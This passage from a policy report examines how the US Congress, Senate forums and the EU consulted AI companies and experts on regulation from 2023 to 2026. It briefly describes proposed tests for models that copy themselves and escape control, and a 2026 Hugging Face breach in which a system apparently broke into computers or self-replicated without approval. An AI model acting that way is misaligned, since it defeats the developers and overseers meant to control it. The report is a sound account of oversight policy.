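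### Whether hearings change anything

A hearing can inform members without changing anyone's behaviour. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) examines whether behaviour changes after hearings about improper payments, which are federal payments that an agency should not have made or that it made in the wrong amount. These payments came to $247 billion in the 2022 fiscal year. Both parties want to reduce them, and the issue attracts little publicity, so members have less reason than usual to perform for the public.

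After an agency's officials testified about improper payments, the agency's rate of such payments fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year. The rate for individual programmes fell by about 0.17 points a year. These improvements are small, since the average rate in 2021 was 5.9%. For one federal highway programme with $697 million in improper payments, the improvement would cut that total by about $99 million. Programmes' reported rates rose at first, probably because agencies that had just faced questions looked harder for errors.

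Even this modest result depends on the method. A version of the model that assumes one lasting drop, instead of a gradual decline, estimates the drop at 1.5 points. Another method, which avoids a known bias in studies of this kind, finds no substantial effect. Laws and presidential orders on improper payments didn't clearly do better than hearings. The law review article *Congress in the Administrative State* argues that oversight hearings significantly affect agencies, but Ban and Hill have the advantage of a countable outcome.

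These findings concern government agencies, which depend on Congress for their budgets. A hearing may have less influence over a frontier developer, because its budget doesn't come from Congress. One committee's chief oversight lawyer told Ban and Hill that "when we yell at the [agency], it actually does matter", and public criticism may also have some effect on developers, since companies dislike bad publicity too.

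### Hearings as performance

Many people who watch hearings conclude that members aren't trying to learn anything. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand*, Park set out to measure this by distinguishing grandstanding from statements that described a situation objectively or asked for facts or expert opinion. Park counted a statement as grandstanding if it praised or denounced someone, took a position on a policy, or asked a question meant to embarrass a witness.

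Park recruited 169 online workers who had passed a short test and asked them to pick which of two paragraphs contained more grandstanding. A computer model trained on their choices then scored about a million statements from 12,820 House hearings between 1997 and 2016, on a scale from 0 to 100. On paragraphs the model had not seen, its scores correlated at 0.7 with those derived from the workers' choices.

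Members grandstanded more when they had less power to make law. The same member's grandstanding score was 0.6 points higher in the minority than in the majority when the president's party did not control the House, and 1.3 points higher when it did. Ordinary members also scored higher on the most powerful committees, where chairs introduce most of the important bills, than they did on other committees. Chairs' statements scored more than four points lower than other members'. Scores were higher in hearings where more members spoke, which Park used as a sign of how much attention a hearing was getting.

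In *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, Park (2023) used the same kind of transcripts to test whether grandstanding helps members win votes. An early version of the paper, quoted in Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021), found that when members grandstand more than they did in the previous Congress, "their vote share tends to increase".

These findings do not establish that hearings are mainly for show. Park's scores are relative, so they can rank statements and members but cannot measure how much of a hearing is grandstanding. They also cover only what members say. A witness may give a careful answer to a hostile question, and written testimony goes into the record however members behave.

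Park's work complicates the case for exploratory hearings. LSE's *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (2024), which summarises a later study, predicts that grandstanding will continue unless, among other things, hearings focus on specific proposals. Yet hearings without a bill attract more officials and researchers as witnesses. An exploratory hearing may therefore bring together unusually knowledgeable people but give members little reason to question them closely.

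### Applying the averages to a hearing on AI

These studies provide a baseline for judging a particular hearing. Officials made up about a third of the witnesses at the average House legislative hearing, so an exploratory AI hearing with company executives and no officials would be unusual, and a reader could reasonably ask why no officials were called. The studies also give reason to pay closer attention to the chair's questions than to those of junior minority members.

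These estimates can't predict what any one hearing will produce. At a hearing with three witnesses, each witness is a third of the list, so an average difference of 1.6 percentage points is much less than one witness. The witness data end in 2018 and the transcripts in 2016, before ChatGPT was released. Most of the estimates come from the House, while the best-known AI hearing of 2023 took place in the Senate. The classification also puts carmakers and frontier developers in the same group, although outsiders can test a new car far more easily than an unreleased model.

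More importantly, none of the witness or grandstanding measures shows whether the testimony was accurate, whether members understood it, or whether it changed a bill. A senator may make a speech for four minutes and ask one precise question in the fifth. Park's method would probably score that turn as grandstanding, even if the answer later became a clause in a law. To find out whether it did, a researcher has to read the transcript and written answers, then look for the same ideas in later bills.

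## The Senate hearings of 2023 with AI executives

Senator Blumenthal's subcommittee held three public hearings on AI in 2023, none of them on a bill. The nine witnesses were five company representatives (from OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia) and four professors. They gave senators a lot of advice about regulation, but none of them was a regulator or other government official, which is unusual for Congress. No one representing workers, artists or consumers testified either.

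### Why the senators said they were acting

Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened the first hearing on 16 May with a recording in which software imitated his voice and read remarks that ChatGPT had written. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he said children had met predators and toxic content online because Congress failed to act on social media, and he wanted Congress to act sooner on AI.

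Durbin gave the same reason. Congress had passed Section 230 to give a new industry time to develop, and he was unhappy with the outcome. The law shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. But he also warned that Congress was "not designed for" rapid change. A Senate built to be slow will struggle to act before harm occurs. Senator Peter Welch wanted to create an agency because he had concluded that Congress could never keep up with technology.

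Altman disputed the comparison with social media. He said that a person uses ChatGPT alone and can check or change what it writes before anyone else sees it, so it needs a different response. The comparison gave Congress a reason to act sooner, but little guidance on what to require.

### What the witnesses proposed in May

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, got the most precise answers of the day. He asked each witness to name two or three specific rules they would make as "queen or king for a day".

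In his opening statement, Altman had suggested that the government might require licences and tests for developing and releasing models "above a threshold of capabilities". He now proposed to Kennedy a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. Before release, a model would have to pass specific safety tests, including of whether it could copy itself and escape from its developer's control. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit whether the model met the standards.

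The effect of this plan depends on the threshold, and Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman to define it. Altman said computing power would be the easiest measure, but the figure would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model could do, such as helping to create new biological agents or manipulating people's beliefs and behaviour. Small companies, researchers and open-source developers (who publish their models for others to use) would face lighter rules if their models fell below the threshold.

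Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for future systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost any task. That fits poorly with his example of manipulation, since he had told Hawley earlier in the hearing that these models' ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns. Depending on how an agency measured persuasion, licensing could have covered products already on sale or applied to nothing for years.

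Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI and leave the technology alone, an approach she called "precision regulation". The law would define high-risk uses and apply the strictest rules to them. People would be told when they were dealing with an AI system and be able to reach a human instead. For the riskier uses, companies would have to assess how their systems might affect the public, including through bias, and attest that they had done so. She told Kennedy that companies should also disclose their training data and how their models perform.

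Hirono objected that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so its use is hard to classify in advance. This is a serious problem for applying use-based rules to general-purpose models. Such rules are easier to apply when someone has already chosen the use, as when a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan. Montgomery pointed out that a company that discriminates in lending is already responsible, whether a person or an AI system made the decision. IBM sold AI to other businesses, so rules on uses would have fallen partly on its customers.

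Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies, proposed a safety review before widespread release, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. A developer would have to argue that a product's benefits outweighed its harms, and qualified outside scientists would judge the argument. An agency would keep monitoring the product after release and could recall it. Marcus also asked for public funding for research into safer AI.

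Marcus was most concerned about products that reach about 100 million people without outside review. The number of users is easier to measure than capability, but a rule based on it would miss a dangerous model that only its developer uses. The Hugging Face breach of 2026 happened during an internal test, so a review before mass release might not have prevented it. The licences Altman proposed would also have covered development, so they would have had a better chance of preventing it.

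### The argument over a new agency

The sharpest disagreement began when Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power, which requires a licence to produce. He asked whether AI needed its own agency. Altman and Marcus said yes. Montgomery said "I don't think so", and Graham replied that he couldn't understand how she could say that about what might be the most transformative technology ever. She accepted, though, that some AI tools might need a licence.

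Montgomery later explained to Senator Chris Coons that she didn't want creating an agency to delay action on present risks, and that existing regulators had authority in their own fields. Coons answered that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine needing a specialised agency as well, she said "Oh, absolutely. Yes." She then encouraged Congress to acquire the skills and resources to regulate AI, without clearly endorsing a new body. By the end, IBM opposed a new agency much less strongly than the exchange with Graham suggests.

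Senators also disagreed with each other. Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said that industries usually capture the agencies that are supposed to regulate them. He proposed giving anyone harmed by AI a federal right to sue. Marcus thought this would be too slow, since a lawsuit can take a decade, and said existing law had gaps, for example on mass-produced misinformation. Hawley replied that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful in itself. Blumenthal was open to an agency but warned that companies would "run circles around" ten agencies if Congress didn't give them enough money and scientific expertise.

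The witnesses agreed more on whether to pause AI development. Hawley asked about an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Marcus had signed it but said he took it "spiritually, not literally", and would rather delay mass release until developers had shown their products were safe. Altman said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and didn't plan to in the next six months, but he preferred safety standards to a fixed pause. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical.

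### What the May hearing left unanswered

Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. The senator suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs and asked about his biggest nightmare, and Altman talked about jobs. The senators got a further answer only because another witness, Marcus, knew enough to object. He told them that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not said what was. Invited to respond, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which he thought could happen in many ways, but he did not describe any of them.

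Several legal questions also went unanswered. Graham asked whether someone harmed by OpenAI's product could sue the company under existing law, and Altman said that was beyond his expertise. Marcus said nobody knew for certain whether Section 230 protected generative AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Altman to commit not to train models on musicians' work without their consent. He said creators should have control and share in the benefits, but he didn't commit.

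Marcus also complained that outsiders did not know what data OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. Hawley went on to a different question instead of asking Altman, who was sitting next to Marcus, about the data. At the end, Blumenthal listed market dominance and national security among the subjects that still needed attention, and said the hearing had raised the hard questions "very successfully but not answered" them.

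### July: forecasts of danger

Thirteen senators attended the May hearing, but five attended the one on 25 July. A few days before the July hearing, seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Blumenthal welcomed them but called them "unspecific and unenforceable", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. He wanted the hearing to move from principles to recommendations that could become law.

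Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concentrated on biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months studying the risk with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making such weapons require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and Anthropic found that existing AI tools could supply parts of it, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei said that if progress continued, there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would supply the rest and let many more people carry out large attacks.

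Amodei made three recommendations. The United States should secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the models on companies' servers. New models should have to pass tests before release, including some by outside experts and government national-security specialists. And Congress should fund research into testing, because without reliable measurements regulation would be a "rubber stamp". Blumenthal mentioned a company that had used graduate students to run tests for which Anthropic had used leading experts. Amodei agreed that testers needed a high level of expertise, but thought it more important that the tests could change as people learned what worked.

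Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, wanted licences for people and organisations working on powerful systems, with independent audits and limits on unacceptable risks. He asked governments to ensure that spending on safety matched spending on making AI more capable. He also wanted several secure laboratories, overseen by more than one country, to research defences against AI that had escaped human control. He estimated that good regulation might cut the chance of such an AI appearing by a factor of 100, but he didn't explain the calculation at the hearing, so the figure is best read as a strong opinion.

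Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported licensing and a national agency, and proposed several other rules. People would have an absolute right to know whether they were dealing with a machine. No algorithm would be allowed to decide to kill a human being. Developers would have to shut down any system that broke into other computers or copied itself. The government would order companies to withdraw any system that broke the rules, and they could sell it again only after showing that the violation would never recur. Russell expected the threat of going out of business to make companies learn how their systems worked.

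Some of Russell's rules would have been severe if enforced. They covered AI that defamed real people, and Marcus had told the May hearing about a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment. A strict regulator might have ordered the leading chatbots withdrawn immediately. Russell anticipated the objection that companies could not prevent such behaviour and said this was no excuse.

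The July witnesses disagreed less than those in May. Russell and Bengio wanted a single agency, while Amodei said he would accept either a new agency or wider powers for existing ones, as long as the tests came quickly. All three supported a duty to report serious failures, and Amodei didn't think it would hold back innovation. California later included a version of that duty in SB 53.

Blumenthal sometimes made the witnesses sound more certain than they were. He said they all agreed that superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away. Amodei repeated that his two-to-three-year forecast was about biology, and said fully autonomous models would take longer, though perhaps not much longer. Bengio said it might take a few years or a couple of decades.

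### How the forecasts look now

Amodei's prediction about biological risk covered July 2025 to July 2026. It concerned what models would be able to do, so the absence of an attack would not prove him wrong. Leicht's complaint that such warnings went beyond the evidence dates from 2024, before that period began, so it doesn't settle the question either. A fair test would measure how much the models of 2025 and 2026 helped people without specialist training, and Amodei wanted Congress to fund that sort of measurement.

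Russell's looser forecast about autonomous systems seems to have held up. The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed three years later, involved the behaviour he had wanted to make grounds for a mandatory shutdown.

Marcus underestimated the pace of progress. In May he guessed that AGI might be 50 years away, and said that in 20 years people would laugh at how little the AI of 2023 could plan. By 2026 the leading models were carrying out long tasks by themselves.

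Russell told the July hearing that people had slightly overstated the threat from China, and that its developers had mostly built inferior copies of American systems. That may have been fair in 2023, but DeepSeek released R1 eighteen months later. Lawmakers who had relied on his assessment would have needed to update it quickly.

### September: licences, science fiction and half measures

By the third hearing, on 12 September, Blumenthal and Hawley had published a framework for legislation. *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, 2023) quoted Blumenthal as saying that executives and experts would "help us shape legislation". Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which was a major investor in OpenAI, praised the framework and supported licences for advanced models and for high-risk uses. He compared them to driving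 licences.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Smith called licensing "indispensable" in some cases but not enough by itself. Agencies such as the FDA would still need to judge AI in their own fields. He wanted "safety brakes" on AI that controlled essential systems such as the electricity grid, so that people could stop it in an emergency. Companies selling AI services would have to know who their customers were, as banks do. Smith also wanted the government to license the cloud companies whose computers run the models, according to Akin's *Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023).

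Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, preferred to rely more on existing law, with extra licensing for AI services in high-risk sectors where necessary. He dismissed uncontrollable AGI as "science fiction". He argued that an AI system takes an input and produces an output, so people can prevent serious harm by requiring a human to approve any critical action.

Dally's safeguard works only if people know which actions are critical and have time to review them, and the 2026 testimony of METR's president suggests they often lack the time. The Hugging Face breach showed that a system less powerful than the uncontrollable AGI Dally had in mind can do harm without anyone's approval.

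Dally also said that no country or company controls a "chokepoint" in AI development. In July Amodei had argued the opposite, that chips and the equipment to make them were bottlenecks the United States should secure. Altman had likewise told the May hearing that the chip supply chain could help the country set international standards. Dally's employer sold many of the chips in question, so export controls would have reduced its sales. The two sides testified on different days, so they never debated the point.

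Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, called the measures that companies tended to favour "half measures". Transparency, efforts to reduce bias and ethical principles were all useful, he said, but they left companies' financial incentives in place. He wanted Congress to regulate the design of AI systems, impose duties of loyalty and care on the companies behind them, and ban some uses, including emotion recognition and predictive policing. Smith agreed that half measures were not good enough, but when Hirono asked what the term meant, he said that Congress still had to define it.

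Hawley asked Smith to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which Hawley understood to be 13, and to verify users' ages. Smith declined to commit the company, because he didn't want to stop children from using AI to learn math. When Hawley asked why parents should trust Microsoft, Smith pointed to the licensing obligation in the senators' framework. Hawley replied that no such obligation existed yet.

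Blumenthal hoped to pass legislation by the end of the year. Kennedy thought senators were "not nearly ready" to write a well-designed bill and would probably take "baby steps". He and Senator Brian Schatz had a narrower bill, which would give consumers the right to know when AI had generated content and who owned the system.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

The senators had released their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, an outline for a bill with no legal force, the week before the hearing, as Conventus Law reported. *Senate subcommittee takes yet another look at AI regulation* (Nelson, 2023) reports that Congress then had two such frameworks, one comprehensive bill and several narrower ones. The table follows Blumenthal's 12 September summary of the framework and compares each point with what witnesses and senators had said at the two earlier hearings.

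| Framework point | Witnesses in May and July | Senators' own earlier views |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for companies developing high-risk AI | Altman proposed licences in May; Bengio and Russell supported them in July | Absent from Blumenthal's opening proposals in May; Graham favoured them |
| Independent oversight body that works with other agencies | Altman, Marcus, Bengio and Russell wanted an agency; Montgomery stressed existing regulators | Welch had proposed a digital commission in 2022; Hawley distrusted agencies |
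| Protection of national and economic security | Amodei wanted to secure the supply chain | Blumenthal raised security in May; Hawley called it a priority in July |
| Transparency, including labels on AI content and data for researchers | All six supported some form of it | Blumenthal proposed disclosure and researcher access before anyone testified |
| Legal liability for harm | Most supported holding companies responsible | Blumenthal proposed it before anyone testified; Hawley wanted a right to sue |

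Licensing is the proposal most likely to have come from testimony. Before the witnesses spoke in May, Blumenthal proposed testing, disclosure, access for researchers, limits on some uses and liability, but not licences. Altman suggested them minutes later. By 25 July, Blumenthal included licensing among the "core standards" on which he said the two parties were reaching agreement. This doesn't prove that Altman persuaded him, since Graham had also argued for licences in May, and Blumenthal had met Altman and other witnesses privately. The senators also changed the test for requiring a licence, from a model's capabilities to the risk of the work.

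Both senators appear to have become more supportive of an agency. Blumenthal said in July that he had "come to the conclusion" that one was necessary. Hawley, who had preferred lawsuits in May, endorsed a plan that included both an agency and lawsuits. PYMNTS reported in *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI* that an independent body would run the licensing system and that companies would be legally liable for harm. This partly answered Hawley's objection to an agency, since people could still sue if the industry captured it.

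Senators Blumenthal and Hawley already held most of their views on liability before the hearings. Blumenthal told the May hearing that he had called for abolishing Section 230 about 15 years earlier. In July he said that witnesses' "feedback" had led him and Hawley to introduce a bill denying AI companies its protection. The witnesses had supported holding companies responsible but had left open how existing law applied. Their testimony probably strengthened the senators' existing position.

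Amodei gave the senators specific ideas about security, a subject they had already raised. Smith also credited the framework with protecting consumers and children, priorities Hawley had set out in July before the witnesses testified. The September testimony came too late to shape the framework's published text, although Blumenthal said he had discussed the subject with Smith outside the hearing.

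Blumenthal's summary did not mention public funding for safety research. Four of the six people who testified before the framework came out had asked for it, and Blumenthal had said in July that a new agency should invest in research. The summary also left out Russell's proposal for mandatory shutdowns and recalls.

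## Closed forums and written consultations

On 13 September 2023, the day after testifying publicly to Blumenthal's subcommittee, Brad Smith of Microsoft attended a Senate meeting on AI that was closed to the public. It was the first of nine AI Insight Forums that majority leader Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich, both Democrats, hosted that autumn with Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young.

The European Union and the United Kingdom relied more on written consultations, which anyone could answer. All three talked to developers at length, but only the EU passed a dedicated law that binds them.

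### Why the senators listened

Schumer explained the format in a speech that June, published as a transcript by CSIS (2023), a Washington think tank. He said that even experts weren't sure which questions policymakers should ask, and that if senators questioned witnesses in five-minute turns on unrelated points, AI would have changed before they had a policy. He wanted people who disagreed to argue at one table, "doing years of work in a matter of months". At an event in July he said that senators and their staff would "just listen", according to VentureBeat. The four hosts later also justified the format by saying that AI did not belong to any single committee.

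The first forum lasted about six hours. Each participant had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, and Schumer and Rounds then led a discussion, as Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*. More than 60 other senators attended, but according to Axios (2023) they could not speak or ask questions.

This arrangement addresses a weakness of hearings. Park found that members grandstand more when more of them speak, and most senators could not speak at the first forum. But those senators also gave up the chance to press a witness, as Blumenthal had pressed Altman in May about his worst fear. Only the hosts and the other guests could have done that at the forum.

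Senator Elizabeth Warren complained to reporters that the executives sat at a big round table while the senators "ask no questions", according to Axios. She also objected to the closed doors, telling the Washington Examiner, in *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*, that if technology billionaires wanted to lobby for rules that protected their near-monopolies, they could do it in public. Hawley refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had complained in June about earlier private briefings, arguing that if senators had identified risks, the public should have a record of them.

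Senator Chuck Schumer said after the first forum that later ones might be open, but all nine stayed closed. The hosts published their opening remarks and the participants' written statements, as in *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* from Schumer's office. They did not publish the discussion, which was supposed to be the advantage of the format, so reporters had to reconstruct it from what participants told them. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) cites an attendee, who asked for anonymity because of the forum's rules, as saying that IBM's chief executive had opposed licensing. IBM's Christina Montgomery had publicly argued against regulating the technology itself four months earlier, so secrecy protected very little in this case.

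### Who attended

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* (2024), which the four hosts wrote after the forums, lists everyone who took part. The list has 174 entries for 169 people, because five people attended two forums each. The table groups the entries by the employer or role listed.

| Forum | Places | Companies, trade and professional bodies | Unions | Nonprofits and think tanks | Academics | State officials and others |
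|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inaugural | 31 | 19 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Innovation | 21 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3. Workforce | 15 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4. High-impact uses | 16 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5. Elections | 18 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 6. Privacy and liability | 16 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Transparency and copyright | 19 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 8. AI risks | 17 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
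| 9. National security | 21 | 10 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 174 | 78 | 16 | 53 | 20 | 7 |

Companies and their associations took 45% of the places, compared with about 15% of witnesses in the congressional hearings that Ban and colleagues studied. Unions were also better represented than at hearings, with 9% of places against 2.3% of witnesses. Federal officials, who make up a quarter of witnesses at hearings, had no places. As in Blumenthal's hearings that year, no head of a federal regulator was there to explain what enforcing a new rule would require.

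Most of the companies were not frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had eight places between them. The rest went to banks, investors, defence contractors, film and music businesses, and firms that use or supply AI.

The categories obscure some differences among participants. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, counts as a think-tank participant because he chaired a think tank. Five of the seven nonprofit places at the national-security forum went to people from security-policy organisations, and only two to civil-liberties groups. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, called that forum perhaps the least balanced of the nine. The total for the inaugural forum is higher than Miller's count of 22, apparently because it includes the deputies Schumer had asked leaders to bring for the afternoon.

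The first forum got the most attention and was one of the least balanced. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, estimated that the people in the room were worth a combined $550 billion. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who attended the fourth forum, told Miller she was unhappy with the balance of the first but glad that later ones were more diverse. Fewer senators attended the later forums. Besides the hosts, Miller lists two at the eighth and five at the ninth.

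### What the forums produced

At the first forum, Schumer asked everyone in the room whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and every hand went up, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight Forum*. He emphasized this result more than any other. But a person could raise a hand for a licensing agency or for a single labelling rule, so senators couldn't tell from the vote what legislation to write. The participants disagreed about whether to create an agency, as the May witnesses had.

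The later forums were shorter and more specific. At the sixth, participants discussed who should pay for harm when one company supplies the training data, another builds the model and a third sells the product. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Miller that most people thought liability should fall on whichever company was best placed to prevent the harm. Courts could use that principle, but they would still have to determine which company was best placed.

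The eighth forum dealt with catastrophic risk. Schumer began by giving each of the 17 participants up to 30 seconds to state their probability that AI would lead to doom. Stuart Russell, who had testified in July, said afterwards that several people had answered zero, and that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter. Russell had strong views of his own, and without a transcript nobody outside the room can check his account. If he was right, senators learned something useful about their advisers. But the exchange took up time, and Russell and others wanted more time to discuss solutions.

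Time was short at most of the forums. The fourth had two hours for 16 participants. An equal share would have been seven and a half minutes each, but several people told Miller that the head of Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, got a notable amount of the time. Dominique Harrison, who studies racial equity, wanted to answer the bankers' optimistic account of AI in lending but did not get another turn. A chair can also run a hearing badly, but the rules of a hearing give each member a turn.

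### The roadmap and the $32 billion

The four senators published their 31-page roadmap on 15 May 2024. Their clearest request was for Congress to raise federal spending on AI outside defence to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. The roadmap's text reads "per year", although a 2026 AP story carried by WFTV gives the figure as a total over three years. The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an earlier federal advisory body, which had proposed $8 billion in 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion from 2026.

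Schumer said after the first forum that one participant had called for $32 billion. His prepared closing remarks for the second, published by Senate Democrats as *Majority Leader Schumer Closing Remarks At The Senate’s Second AI Insight Forum*, say that "almost all" the experts wanted robust, sustained federal investment. The roadmap says that *all* of them agreed on at least the commission's funding levels. A transcript would show whether one of these accounts is imprecise or a few people changed their minds during the discussion.

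On regulation, the roadmap mostly left the questions to committees. It backed a comprehensive privacy law and a few existing bills, but otherwise it usually "encourages the relevant committees to consider" something. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) sorts the roadmap's proposals into funding, new legislation and areas for further study. Even under legislation, many of the proposals are only requests for a committee to consider whether to write a bill.

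The roadmap left committees most of the questions that matter for frontier developers. They were to decide when a developer should have to test a model before release, whether the law needed new liability standards, and when to restrict exports of powerful systems. They were also to define artificial general intelligence and estimate how likely it was. The roadmap favoured rules based on what a model can do, which is close to what Altman had proposed in May 2023. But it recommended neither licences nor a new agency, although Schumer had called the question of an agency one of the biggest the Senate had to answer.

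Schumer had always said that committees would write the laws. He said in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap* that more than 70 senators had attended at least one forum and that he hoped Congress would pass legislation by the end of the year. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had expected the first forum to be a "nothingburger" but said she learned a lot. So the forums probably educated senators, which was part of their purpose.

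Critics thought the forums had done harm. Kak and Myers West, who led the AI Now Institute, called them "a stalling tactic" that had diverted the momentum for regulation into a closed process dominated by industry. According to Axios (2024), a group of advocacy organisations published a "shadow report" in which they argued that any future effort should begin with civil society.

The dates partly support the charge of delay. Eleven months passed between Schumer's speech and the roadmap, and Rounds said only after the last forum that it was time for committees "to actually step in". But committees kept working in the meantime. Blumenthal and Hawley had published their framework before the first forum met, and the forums did not prevent committees from voting on the several AI bills that senators introduced that autumn.

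### The European Union: consultation, then a law

The European Commission began by asking for written comments on a white paper, published in February 2020, that set out options for regulating AI. It took comments until June and received 1,215 responses, according to the memorandum attached to its later proposal. Companies and business associations sent 352 of them, individuals 406, civil-society groups and unions 160, and academic bodies 152. Public authorities and others sent the rest. Business supplied 29% of the responses, whereas it held 45% of the places at the Senate forums.

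The main question for respondents was what the law should contain, because Ursula von der Leyen had already promised AI legislation in 2019 as a candidate for Commission president. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Companies kept talking to officials throughout. In September 2023, the general counsel of the software company Adobe told Jalonick and O'Brien that the company had been discussing the Act with Europe for four years.

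The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses and put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as choosing whom to hire or who gets a loan. ChatGPT did not fit this approach, because a chatbot has no single intended purpose. Hirono raised the same problem with IBM's use-based rules. Under the 2021 text, most of the duties would have fallen on whoever put the model to a high-risk use.

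National governments had been discussing "general-purpose" systems since late 2021, before ChatGPT came out. The Council adopted its position on them in December 2022, a few days after the launch. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and wrote specific duties for the developers of such models. That November, France, Germany and Italy resisted, preferring codes of conduct that companies would write for themselves. France and Germany had young AI companies they hoped would compete with the American ones. The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that kept binding duties, and the Act came into force on 1 August 2024.

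The final text sets two levels of duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold California later chose for SB 53.

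OpenAI tried to shape the EU's AI Act before most people had heard of the company. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), TIME published documents it had obtained from the Commission, including a paper that OpenAI sent officials in September 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk merely because someone could use it in a high-risk way. The company made this request for lighter treatment eight months before Altman proposed licences to the Senate. The Parliament's 2023 text did not treat such systems as inherently high-risk, but OpenAI's lobbying may not have been the cause, since Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes and there was a reasonable case for them.

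The written consultation also gives too favourable a picture of who was heard. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The group campaigns against corporate influence, but its figures come from the Commission's public register. Congress has no comparable register, so nobody can make the same count for senators.

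### Writing the code of practice

The Act states the duties for general-purpose models in broad terms, so the Commission organised the drafting of a more detailed code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the first meeting in September 2024, including developers, academics, rights-holders and civil-society groups. Independent experts wrote the code. Yoshua Bengio, who had testified in the Senate in July 2023, chaired one of the working groups.

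The experts published three drafts for comment between November 2024 and March 2025. They missed their May deadline and finished on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. Developers had separate workshops with the chairs, and civil-society groups complained that this gave the companies better access. The separate workshops had a practical reason, since only the developers knew how they tested their models, but other participants could not challenge what the companies said there.

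OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the law and show by other means that it does.

### What applies now

The Act's bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine those developers since August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

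The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into products such as medical devices will start on 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendments also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, and this ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

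The part of the Act that Europe consulted on in 2020 has therefore yet to take effect, while the duties that lawmakers added late are in force. One reason is that the rules for high-risk systems depend on detailed technical standards, which were not ready. In September 2023, Schumer said the EU "went too fast" and would have to pull back, Axios reported. He was partly right about the high-risk rules, but not about the duties on frontier developers.

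### The United Kingdom: engagement without a statute

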